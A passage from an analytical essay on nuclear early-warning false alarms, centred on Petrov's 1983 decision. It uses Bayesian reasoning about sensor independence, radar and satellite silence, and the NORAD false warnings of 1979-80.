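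The Soviet Union had a similar false alarm of a large attack in January 1978. During a senior party official's visit to a radar site in the Far East, the commander demonstrated the system by running its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Podvig writes that the data showed a missile attack from China and that the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. The size of an apparent attack doesn't help identify this type of error, because people who write training data try to make it look like the attack they expect.

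The Norwegian case of 25 January 1995 involved only one rocket, a Black Brant XII that scientists launched from the Andøya range in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres, which brought it into view of the Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk. By all indications, the warning system raised an alarm.

Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that the notice never reached the radar operators. The rocket was also much larger than any Norway had previously launched from the site, which may have added to the confusion. It may thus have alarmed the operators partly because it did not fit their idea of a normal Norwegian launch, whereas Tyler raised no alarm at Pearl Harbor because he took the approaching planes for a normal flight.

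The incident became famous because President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising nuclear forces, to confer with the military leadership. Podvig doubts this. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. An early news report claimed that Russian missile defences had shot down the rocket, although Russia had none in the region. The news agency withdrew the story about an hour later.

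Podvig says that even if Yeltsin did use the terminal, under the standard procedure he could have issued only the preliminary command, which would have made a later launch order possible but would not have launched any missiles. No account suggests that he issued it. Podvig's doubts also affect the model by Barrett and colleagues, which relied on this one case to estimate how leaders behave. If Yeltsin never considered a nuclear response, that estimate has no case to support it.

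A single rocket would have been far too small for a massive attack, so Petrov's argument would have given the right answer in 1995. But a high-altitude nuclear explosion would require only one missile, and a rocket flying near the Norwegian coast could have come from a submarine. The Norwegian rocket is therefore weaker support for dismissing small numbers of missiles than its harmless outcome suggests.

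### When is it reasonable to trust an expectation?

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* is the best-known study of the warnings before that attack. According to the summary by its publisher, Stanford University Press, she explains that the information was scattered across several agencies and that some of it was lost among signals pointing to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. In the foreword, the strategist Thomas Schelling warns of "a poverty of expectations" and of a preoccupation with dangers that are "familiar rather than likely".

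Petrov's expectation is open to the same criticism. He was familiar with the idea of a massive first strike from his training, but hearing it repeatedly was not evidence that an American attack would take this form.

The political scientist Robert Jervis was more sympathetic to people who rely on expectations. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he agrees that decision-makers tend to see what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident of their theory. He cites an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with mismatched suits and colours than ordinary cards, and sometimes mistook them for ordinary cards at first. But Jervis denies that fitting evidence to one's beliefs is necessarily irrational, and writes that "too little rigidity can be as bad as too much". He argues that nobody can interpret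 a fact without some theory, and that people should not abandon a theory that explains a great deal as soon as an observation seems to contradict it.

Jervis's example is the astronomer Lalande, who noticed in 1795 that a star had apparently moved. Lalande knew that stars do not shift like that, so he crossed out one observation and put a question mark beside the other. The "star" was Neptune, which was not discovered until half a century later. Jervis does not think we should be quick to condemn him, because most odd observations really are mistakes, and an astronomer who pursued all of them would make no progress. An officer at a warning centre with frequent false alarms is in much the same position.

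Still, Jervis thinks that people err more often by holding on to an established view than by giving it up too easily. Bruner and Postman found that their subjects tended to settle on an interpretation after very little confirmation, and that some then stuck to it whatever they saw. This is a reason to worry about Petrov's early hunch, because if he had made up his mind at the first siren, he might have found a reason to reject whatever came next.

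As with the computer's checks, the small number of missiles counts as a reason for Petrov's decision only if he would have judged an alarm showing hundreds differently. Suppose that hundreds of missiles would appear in 90 percent of alarms caused by an attack and in 10 percent of those caused by a fault. Seeing hundreds would then multiply the odds of an attack by nine and raise its probability in the worked example from 9 percent to about 46 percent. Petrov's later statements suggest that he would have taken such an alarm more seriously, but nobody can know.

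Other Soviet officers also tended to dismiss what they did not expect. In the mid-1970s a technical malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, because the others recognised that the order was a mistake. The incident supports his view that operators who knew their equipment was unreliable provided some protection against false alarms. However, some of them might also have ignored a genuine order if it had arrived without a visible crisis.

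Before the Iranian revolution, American intelligence analysts made an argument with almost the same logic as Petrov's. They expected the Shah to use force against any protesters who seriously threatened him, so when he did not, they concluded that the protesters were weak. Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs* takes this example from Jervis's later review of the intelligence failure. Petrov expected any American attack to use hundreds of missiles, so when he saw only five, he concluded that there was no attack. Both arguments depend on an assumption about how someone else would behave, and the analysts' assumption about the Shah was wrong.

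Someone who turns out to be right has not necessarily reasoned better, either. Jervis points out that Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who favoured appeasement, fitted each of Hitler's actions into their existing beliefs in much the same way, but Churchill's beliefs happened to be correct. Likewise, Petrov did not necessarily reason better than Tyler. Petrov deserves credit for using the size of the attack as evidence, whereas Tyler did not take size into account. But Petrov knew less about American plans than Tyler knew about the bombers, and on a different night his premise might have misled him just as badly.

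### An adversary who knows the expectation

The Neptune comparison is limited because an enemy, unlike a planet, might try to look like a mistake. Jervis notes that anyone who estimates another state's intentions must allow for deception. Schelling's foreword, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), includes "genuine novelty introduced by the enemy" among the ingredients of surprise.

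If Soviet officers dismissed every attack with fewer than, say, twenty missiles, an attacker who knew this could start with nineteen. The worked example's 0.02 probability that an attack would be small would then be too low, because many of the attacks worth planning would be small. If it rose to 0.25, seeing so few missiles would only halve the odds of an attack instead of dividing them by 25, and the probability of an attack would be about 5 percent rather than 0.4 percent.

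An attack with so few missiles would also need a useful target, and the warning system itself was an obvious one. In May 2001 a fire at the satellite control centre near Moscow cut off contact with all four of Russia's working early-warning satellites, and Podvig writes that the country had no warning from space for almost four months. A single warhead could presumably have done at least as much damage in 1983. The main attack could then have followed without any satellite warning.

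But the trick would have worked badly against Soviet procedures. Deceiving Petrov would have gained an attacker some time, but the first warheads to explode on Soviet territory would have confirmed the attack. The radars could still have detected the main attack as it approached, and the Soviet forces were designed to retaliate even after absorbing it.

A state can also make its expectations harder to exploit by keeping them vague. Since 2024, the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons have included reliable data on a "massive launch" of aircraft, missiles and other air and space weapons. A separate condition, in place since 2020, covers ballistic missiles launched at Russia or its allies. It mentions no minimum number, so an adversary cannot tell from the doctrine how many ballistic missiles Russia would regard as too few to matter. Podvig suggests that such statements may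 be meant to make an attacker's calculations more uncertain.

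## What makes a second source independent

After reporting one launch, the system reported four more. People usually become more confident as matching reports accumulate, but this is justified only if the reports are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

### Independence once the facts are settled

Two sensors are independent if, once you know whether there is an attack, knowing one sensor's report doesn't help you predict the other's. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Independent sensors that work will still usually agree, because a real attack sets off both.

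Suppose you know for certain that there is no attack, and you hear that one sensor has raised an alarm. If the other sensor is independent, this gives you no reason to expect an alarm from it too. The same must hold during an attack, when a detection by one sensor should not make a detection by the other more or less likely. With R₁ and R₂ for the two alarms, the conditions are:

P(R₂ | attack, R₁) = P(R₂ | attack)

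P(R₂ | no attack, R₁) = P(R₂ | no attack)

When both conditions hold, the likelihood ratios multiply. In the earlier worked example, a system that raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000 had a ratio of 950, and its alarm left the probability of an attack at 9 percent. An alarm from a second, independent system that performs equally well would raise the ratio to 950 × 950, or 902,500, and the probability to 99 percent.

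Now suppose that some false alarms have a cause that sets off both systems at once. The invented figures below show how quickly the second alarm loses its value:

| Share of each system's false alarms that come from a common cause | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of attack after both alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 902,500 | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | about 17,700 | 64% |
| Half | about 1,800 | 15% |
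| All, because the second system merely repeats the first | 950 | 9% |

Even the 1 in 20 makes double false alarms much more frequent. Two independent systems would both raise a false alarm on only one night in a million, whereas the common cause sets both off on one night in 20,000. Nearly all double false alarms then come from the common cause, so an engineer who wants fewer of them should look for what the systems share before trying to improve either one.

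### Five launches seen by one satellite

If the five launch reports had been independent, their combined likelihood ratio would have been 950 to the fifth power, or about 770 trillion. The odds of an attack would then have been about 77 billion to 1, and Petrov would have had no good reason to doubt the warning.

All five reports came from Cosmos 1382, and the same program processed them. If Forden and colleagues are right about the cause, the reports also shared one angle of sunlight, which different clouds began to reflect in turn. The five flashes would then have been separate physical events, but not independent ones, because the alignment that produced the first made the others likely.

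Suppose that after one false launch report, the chance of each further one is 90 percent, compared with 95 percent in a real attack. The four extra reports then raise the probability of an attack only from 9 percent to about 11 percent. This calculation ignores what the small total suggests about the size of an attack. An officer who thinks that faults usually pass quickly, and puts the chance of each further false report at 50 percent, should raise the probability of an attack to about 55 percent. Petrov did not know about the sunlight, so he could not tell which figure was closer to the truth. He should have given the extra reports some weight, but much less than he would give four more witnesses.

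In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann study a similar question about witnesses and instruments of unknown reliability, which either report the truth or answer at random. They show that two such instruments that agree are not always better evidence than one instrument that gives the same answer twice.

If an instrument has a 20 percent chance of being reliable and, when unreliable, gives a "yes" 10 percent of the time whatever the facts, one "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Two from separate instruments of this kind have a combined ratio of about 12, while two from the same instrument have a ratio of 26. An instrument that answers at random would rarely give two in a row, so the second "yes" is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

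The result depends on the unreliable instrument's answers being random and independent of each other. If a fault that causes one false "yes" always causes the next one too, the ratio for two answers is only 3.5, the same as for one answer. Reflected sunlight was much closer to this kind of fault, because the sun stayed in nearly the same position and the program presumably processed the fifth flash the same way as the first.

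Bovens and Hartmann also examine coherence, meaning how well a set of reports fits together. They prove that no ranking by coherence alone always puts the more probable set higher, even if the witnesses are equally reliable and the sets were equally probable beforehand. Their proof assumes independent witnesses. Agreement is an even poorer guide to the truth when witnesses are not independent, because a shared error can make all their reports agree.

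Extra people don't necessarily help either. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), Podvig counts at least three layers of assessment above the satellite command centre and is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. But three more groups of officers looking at the same satellite data would have shared its errors, however carefully they thought. The early-warning army's command post was better placed because it also received the radar data.

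### A different angle and different physics

The designers had tried to avoid depending on one satellite at a time. Podvig writes that four working satellites were enough to watch the American missile fields around the clock, but the full system had room for nine so that several could observe the same area at once. His table of launches shows seven working on the night of the alarm. Each had about six hours of useful viewing a day, for a total of about 42 hours, so on average between one and two had the fields in view. The accounts of the night do not cover whether a second satellite was in position or what it saw.

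In March 1984, six months after the alarm, the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1546 into geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union "apparently" began dedicating such a satellite, over the eastern Atlantic, to backing up the other warning satellites. The missile fields would then always be visible from two very different angles, so sunlight reflected towards one satellite would miss the other.

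This made the two views independent with respect to sunlight, but they still had other things in common. The new satellite was the same first-generation type as the old ones. Serpukhov-15 controlled both the new and the old satellites, from two stations about a kilometre apart, according to *EKS*, Hendrickx's article on Russia's warning satellites. A flaw in the sensor design could therefore have affected both views, and so could a software flaw if they used the same program.

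The system did not always have the second viewing angle, either. By Podvig's estimates, the last of the early geosynchronous satellites stopped working in January 1987, and the next was not launched until late October. The system therefore lacked this protection at the autumn equinox, when Forden and colleagues think it was most needed.

Dual phenomenology goes further by requiring two sensors that work on different physical principles. Hart and Goldwater called it a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American system. Sunlight on a cloud can look like missile exhaust to an infrared sensor, but it does not produce a radar echo like a warhead's. The moonrise that caused a false alarm at the Thule radar in 1960 would not have looked like a missile launch to an infrared satellite.

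Confirming a warning with a second, independent source takes time. *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15, so leaders who insisted on both would have lost at least ten minutes. The Soviet Union also lacked a second kind of evidence for some attacks. Its designers had deliberately not tasked the satellites with detecting submarine missiles, so only radars could have warned of them before they landed.

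Using sensors that work on two different physical principles protects only against errors that arise before their data are combined. Satellite and radar data may later pass through the same computer or cable, where a single error can affect both, as happened in the United States in 1979 and 1980.

### Simulated missiles in the live system

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's warning screens showed a large Soviet attack on North America. NORAD was testing software on its main warning computers, and data simulating a missile attack were "inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The National Security Archive calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion.

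The same attack appeared simultaneously on screens at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. An officer who called the other command posts would have found them seeing the same attack, but their agreement would not have confirmed it, because all the screens displayed the output of one computer.

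Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the warning centre was in touch with the radar sites, where crews saw no missiles. Their reports were independent evidence because the crews were looking at their own equipment, not at NORAD's display.

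It is unclear how seriously NORAD took the warning. The National Security Archive reports that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". But NORAD's briefers told Senator Hart that officials had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. The briefers had an obvious interest in saying so, because they were explaining an embarrassing failure. They also told him that NORAD had asked for a separate testing computer but had not received the money for it.

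Sources disagree about the date of the best-known part of the story, a 3 a.m. phone call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. According to Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, called to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* links them to the night of 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 would fit the June night, when a fault was filling the displays with twos and zeros, but the figure of 250 would not.

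### The chip that wrote missile counts

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a fault in the equipment that prepared these messages replaced zeros with twos at random, so different command posts received different numbers.

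The first of these errors, on 28 May, lasted only seconds. The one on 3 June kept American forces on alert for about half an hour. The times below are Eastern Daylight Time and mostly follow the reconstruction in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*:

| Time | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | |
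| 2:27 | | Strategic Air Command sends crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD gives the all-clear, since no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | Strategic Air Command's display apparently clears | Crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 land-based missiles | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference |
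| 2:40 | | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally answers "no" |
| 2:57 | | The conference ends |
| 2:58 | | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The sources disagree on some details. Hart and Goldwater put the start of the incident a minute later. They also say that Strategic Air Command phoned NORAD almost immediately and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch, a call that no other account mentions. In their version, the Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

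The duty officers had good evidence that the displays were wrong. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that the sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's missile counts. The boards showed missiles but no detections, so Brown thought the officers had known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. The Pentagon's display also showed that all 220 land-based missiles had already landed, which everyone in the building could tell was wrong.

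The alert lasted half an hour anyway. Strategic Air Command moved its crews as a precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground are easy to destroy. The faulty equipment also kept producing new numbers, so an all-clear at 2:28 did not explain the 2,020 missiles displayed at 2:31. NORAD could not see the false warnings because its own screen received the data by another route, and it had no display of the messages it was sending out. It could truthfully report that its sensors were clear, but could not explain why missiles appeared on everyone else's screens.

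The move to a threat assessment conference at 2:49 is harder to understand. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer called it to end the incident and ensure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* calls this "way too generous", because NORAD had judged the information false nine minutes earlier. The conference also set off new precautions, including the Pacific Command's take-off.

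NORAD then put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warning recurred. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the one at the alternate command centre in Maryland showed 2,020. Crews again ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD formally rejected the warning within four minutes, but Strategic Air Command did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display. According to the US Department of Defense, NORAD had installed a program after 3 June to catch a repeat of the error, but it did not catch this one.

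Investigators blamed a chip that cost less than 50 cents. It was probably at fault, but replacing zeros with twos can't produce the 6 missiles shown at the Pentagon or the 9,000 that one display had shown on 28 May. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests.

Several of the repairs gave officers a second source that did not depend on the first. NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and a program to check that each message matched its source data. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The officer could do this because the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles fed all four main command posts directly. The northern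 radars reported only through NORAD, so officers elsewhere could not check a count attributed to those radars in the same way.

NORAD also switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This avoided the faulty equipment, but all the command posts then received the same information, so a new error could have appeared on every screen at once. The officers on 3 June had recognised the false data partly because their screens disagreed.

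NORAD later built a separate site for testing software, which kept simulated attacks out of the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The report blamed poor management and inadequate computers for the system's wider shortcomings. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO testimony given some four years after the false warnings, reported that false events had still not stopped.

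Independent sources can also be wrong at the same time by coincidence. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that a false alert could have been more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test. The satellites would then have detected real launches while the computer displayed imaginary ones.

An alert can create its own apparent confirmation. In 1980, journalists asked what would happen if Soviet officers detected American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert in response, and a defence official would not rule out a chain reaction. Soviet preparations would have looked to an American officer like separate evidence of an attack, even though the American false alarm had caused them.

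### Checklists and judgement

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the officers had handled the false data well and that the United States had not been close to war. They were more worried about whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that came while they were still searching for the source of false data.

This led the senators to ask about checklists. Officers under the pressure of an attack would need procedures worked out beforehand. But the senators doubted whether a checklist could cover every situation, and whether training gave officers the right balance between following it and using their own judgement, and they did not answer either question.

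*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues that the officers deferred to the checklist too readily. It gave them no option for saying they distrusted the system, and they apparently did not feel free to invent one. The problem lay partly in how far people trust displays and partly in how the procedures treated evidence. Each new missile count restarted the response as if it were a new warning, even though the same equipment had already produced an impossible count. Even if nobody had foreseen a faulty chip, a checklist could have required officers to check which sensor had detected the missiles and whether the count had reached them by more than one route.

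A checklist is hard to rely on when the second source it sends officers to is broken or under attack. The stray data that worried the senators poses a similar problem, because an enemy who could make one channel unreliable might hope that officers would distrust the others too.

### What Russia's sensors can confirm today

Russia's current warning satellites, called Tundra, probably have look-down capability, the ability to detect a missile against the Earth as well as against space. They could therefore provide evidence of submarine launches, which the old system was not designed to do. But a sensor looking down at the Earth also picks up sunlit clouds, so it has to distinguish them from rocket exhaust.

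Hendrickx describes ultraviolet sensors as one possible solution. The ozone layer absorbs almost all sunlight in part of the ultraviolet range, so a sensor for those wavelengths would detect rocket exhaust without a bright background. A Russian company developed such detectors, but Hendrickx found no evidence that the Tundra satellites carry them. The satellites do appear to carry instruments for detecting nuclear explosions, which would provide a third kind of evidence, but from the same spacecraft.

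The number of Tundra satellites that still work is uncertain. In March 2025, *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025) put the number at three. In December, Podvig concluded in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) that perhaps only one still worked, because the others had stopped making the regular manoeuvres that keep them on station. He partly withdrew this conclusion four days later in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026).

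Two other satellite trackers, Jonathan McDowell and Scott Tilley, had pointed out that the high points of four satellites' orbits had stayed roughly in place, or had all begun to shift together, in a way that looked planned. Their agreement adds only a little, since both were interpreting the same orbits. Tilley had also picked up radio activity consistent with normal operations, which is a different kind of evidence. Podvig accepted that the satellites might be working but still thought the missing manoeuvres were a bad sign.

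The status page *Early warning* lists four satellites that may have been operational in January 2026. Four are thought to be enough for continuous coverage of all likely launch areas, but reliable detection would probably require all ten satellites in the full system. Some of the ten are meant to fly in geosynchronous orbit, but none of the six launches so far has put a satellite there.

The radars are in better condition, though there are important doubts about some of them. Ukrainian drones attacked the site at Armavir in May 2024 and apparently damaged both of its radars. *Early warning* still lists them as operational, but *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (August 2026) says it is not known whether they have resumed work. The radar at Orsk was also reportedly attacked, but there is no clear evidence of damage. The Soviet Union chose Olenegorsk for detecting missiles from the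 United States, but it is uncertain whether the old radar there still works or whether its replacement has been completed. *Early warning* lists the other northern radars, at Pechora and Vorkuta, as operational.

Russia can therefore probably still get both kinds of evidence of an attack with American land-based missiles, though it can't count on the satellites to detect every launch. If the satellites missed the attack, the first warning would come from the radars about 15 minutes before the warheads arrived, with no earlier infrared report to support it. Podvig does not think this is necessarily cause for alarm, because Russia has never relied on satellites as much as the United States has. It had no working warning satellites for a time after the last of the old ones failed.

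## When silence from other sensors is evidence

The computer reported five launches, but neither the staff watching the satellite's pictures nor the ground radars reported any missiles to Petrov. At different times he gave each silence as a reason for calling the alarm false. But the radars could not have detected a missile until about 15 minutes after launch, so when he decided, less than five minutes after the first siren, only the staff's silence was evidence about whether there was an attack.

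### How much a silence is worth

Suppose your sister says she posted you a letter on Monday, and you aren't sure you believe her. Letters take a day and the post comes at noon. An empty letterbox on Tuesday morning is no reason to doubt her, because the letter wouldn't be there yet. If the letterbox is still empty on Wednesday evening, you have good reason to doubt her, though not proof, since letters sometimes get lost.

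Silence from a sensor works the same way. It counts against an attack only so far as the sensor would probably have reported one by now. Let d be the probability that the sensor would already have reported a real attack, and f the probability that it would already have reported a false one. Then:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − d) / (1 − f)

If a sensor has probability d of detecting a real attack and probability f of raising a false alarm, its silence multiplies the odds of an attack by (1 − d)/(1 − f). Before any missile can come into view, d is zero and f is usually tiny, so this ratio is about 1 and silence barely changes the odds. If d is 0.95 and f is 0.001, the ratio is about 0.05, so silence divides the odds by about 20. An alarm from the same sensor would multiply them by 950.

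If a sensor had the same rate of false alarms but detected only half of all attacks, its alarm would still multiply the odds of an attack by 500, but its silence would only halve them. A low rate of false alarms therefore makes a sensor's alarms trustworthy, but the value of its silence as evidence depends almost entirely on how many attacks it would miss. Petrov reportedly considered the radars more reliable than the satellites, which would make their silence stronger evidence only if he meant that they rarely missed anything.

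In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) treats an observation as favouring whichever hypothesis made it more probable. If finding something would support a hypothesis, then looking for it without success must count against the hypothesis, though perhaps only slightly. Sober therefore rejects, as a general rule, the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. For example, a fossil intermediate between two species is strong evidence that they share an ancestor, while failing to find one is weak evidence that they don't, because so few animals leave fossils that anyone discovers.

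Sober also discusses a fishing story that goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone fishes a lake with a net whose holes are so large that fish under ten inches long swim through. Every fish in the catch is longer than ten inches, and the person concludes that the lake has no smaller ones. The catch would have looked the same however many small fish there were, so their absence from it is not evidence that the lake has none.

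The first generation of Soviet warning satellites was not meant to detect missiles launched from submarines. Most of Russia's warning satellites were still of that type in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar operators. The absence of a satellite warning would have been good evidence against a large attack from the American missile fields, but almost no evidence against a single missile from a submarine off Norway, which an officer might have feared.

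### Four reasons for hearing nothing

An officer who has received no report of missiles from a sensor could be in any of four situations, which can look identical to him.

| Why there is no report | Effect on the odds of an attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor was watching, would probably have detected an attack by now, and detected nothing | Lowers them | American satellites during the false alarm of 3 June 1980 |
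| No missile could have come into view yet | None | Soviet radars in the first 15 minutes after a launch from Montana |
| The sensor was not working | None, unless an attack might have disabled it | Russian satellites after the control-centre fire of May 2001 |
| Nobody asked the operators, or nobody passed on their answer | None | Possibly the Soviet radars on the night of Petrov's alarm |

On 3 June 1980, NORAD gave its first all-clear three minutes after submarine-launched missiles appeared on Strategic Air Command's display. That was long enough for real missiles to have shown up in the satellite data that NORAD was receiving.

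An officer often does not know whether a sensor is working. If a sensor detects 95 percent of attacks when it works, but there is only an even chance that it is working, the chance of silence during an attack is about 52 percent, compared with 5 percent for a sensor known to be working. Silence then roughly halves the odds of an attack instead of dividing them by twenty. A routine test signal that shows the sensor is working can therefore be more useful than a better sensor.

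Losing contact with a sensor can even be evidence of an attack. If a station goes off the air by accident on one night in a hundred, but an attacker would knock it out in one attack out of five, then losing contact with it multiplies the odds of an attack by about 20. An officer who records the lost contact as "nothing detected" wrongly treats it as evidence against an attack.

The last row of the table concerns people more than equipment. An operator with nothing to report may not call anyone, so an officer can take a colleague's silence as evidence that no missiles are coming when the colleague simply has no information. The officer can ask, but with two lines open and less than five minutes, there isn't time to ask everyone.

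### The people watching the pictures

Petrov's accounts leave little doubt that at least the visual operators gave him an answer. He told the BBC that they said they had registered no missiles, and Podvig also writes that Petrov checked for visual confirmation before making his report. The operators saw the pictures live, so they could answer within minutes.

The operators' pictures almost certainly came from the satellite that had raised the alarm. *Nuclear War* (Libak, 2004), a Danish journalist's article based on an interview with Petrov, names it as Cosmos 1382, which agrees with the reconstruction by Forden and colleagues. The operators probably used its smaller wide-angle telescopes, whereas the computer used the main infrared sensor. So they had a separate view of the scene, but from the same place and through the same radio link.

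The satellite had a poor view of the United States. According to Forden and colleagues, northern Europe lay in darkness directly beneath the satellite, and the line between night and day ran across the North Pole. The United States was in sunlight, but the curve of the Earth made it appear as a thin, unrecognisable strip at the edge of the planet. The operators were therefore looking for a flame in broad daylight. A missile would have been easier to see once it had climbed above the strip and had black space behind it.

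Glare may have made this harder, because sunlight strong enough to set off the infrared sensor could also have washed out part of the operators' picture. However, the sun can only have been roughly in line with the satellite and Malmstrom, since it was about two in the afternoon in Montana and the sun was well above the horizon.

The operators could also see a missile only during the few minutes before its engines burned out. By the time Petrov decided, their silence about the first missile was almost as informative as it would ever be. Ten more minutes of blank pictures would have added nothing, because the pictures would have been blank in a real attack too.

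After accounting for the small number of missiles, the odds of an attack in the worked example were about 0.004 to 1. Suppose that the operators would report no missiles in 98 percent of false alarms and, because of the distance and the light, in 30 percent of attacks. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.98, or about 0.31, so their report cuts the odds to about a third of what they were, or about 0.001 to 1. The report is useful evidence, but its effect is modest compared with that of the number of missiles, which divided the odds by 25.

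If glare would have hidden the missiles in 90 percent of attacks, the ratio rises to 0.92 and the operators' report is almost worthless. The 98 percent may also be too high. If sunlight on clouds caused the computer's false alarm, the operators were looking at the same clouds and were more likely than usual to report missiles that were not there. If they would have said "no missiles" in only 70 percent of such false alarms, the ratio is 0.43 instead of 0.31.

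The value of the operators' report of "no missiles" depends on what they saw. They might have seen nothing unusual, or they might have seen bright patches and recognised them as clouds. The second answer would have been much more valuable because it would have explained the alarm. A person watching for a minute or two might tell a reflection from a missile even if the program did not, because a missile climbs and moves across the picture while a reflection stays roughly where the cloud is. But Petrov and his colleagues learned the cause only after a long investigation, so the operators probably did not identify it for him that night.

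Soviet procedure in effect gave the operators' silence a likelihood ratio of 1, since the duty officer had to follow the computer. This was partly because the satellites' designers, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, took particular pride in having computers rather than people make the assessment. A better reason was that an operator watching a sunlit strip could easily miss a real launch, but that justifies giving the operators' silence little weight rather than none.

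PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile article from a Russian nuclear policy institute, treats a change in Petrov's statements about these operators as a sign of embellishment. In some interviews he stressed that the rules forbade him to use their information, and in others he said that their failure to confirm the launches had helped him decide. But the two statements are compatible, because an officer can find evidence persuasive while knowing that the protocol excludes it, and Petrov made both statements in the BBC interview.

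### The radars at five minutes and at twenty

At five minutes, the likelihood ratio of radar silence is 1, meaning that silence is equally likely whether or not there is an attack. The odds in the worked example therefore stay at about 0.001 to 1, even if the officer fully trusts his radars and their faults are unrelated to those of the satellites.

By about twenty minutes after the first launch, all five missiles should have risen above the horizon. Suppose the radars would still show nothing in 5 percent of attacks and 99 percent of false alarms. The likelihood ratio is now about 0.05, and the odds of an attack fall to roughly 0.00006 to 1, or about 1 in 17,000. The empty screen was worthless as evidence at five minutes, but it is now the most valuable evidence available apart from the small number of missiles.

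The four starting points from the earlier sections now give:

| Chance of attack that night | Chance of such a false alarm that night | After counting only five missiles | After the operators' report, at 5 minutes | After radar silence, at 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 28% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 10% | 0.6% |
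| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 92% | 37% |

In the two middle rows, the radar evidence resolves the uncertainty left by the satellite evidence. In the bottom row, an officer who expected war and strongly trusted the computer should still think an attack very likely at five minutes. Fifteen minutes later, he should think it less likely than not, but far from impossible.

The 5 percent miss rate may be too low for the Soviet radars of 1983. According to Podvig's list of radar sites, the old radar at Olenegorsk faced north-west, while the new one at Pechora, which entered service in 1984, faced almost due north. A missile from Montana to Moscow would probably have crossed Olenegorsk's field of view. One aimed at silos in the Urals or Kazakhstan would have come nearly straight over the Pole and might have passed to the east of it. If the radars would have missed 30 percent of five-missile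 attacks, their silence at twenty minutes would reduce the odds of such an attack only about threefold.

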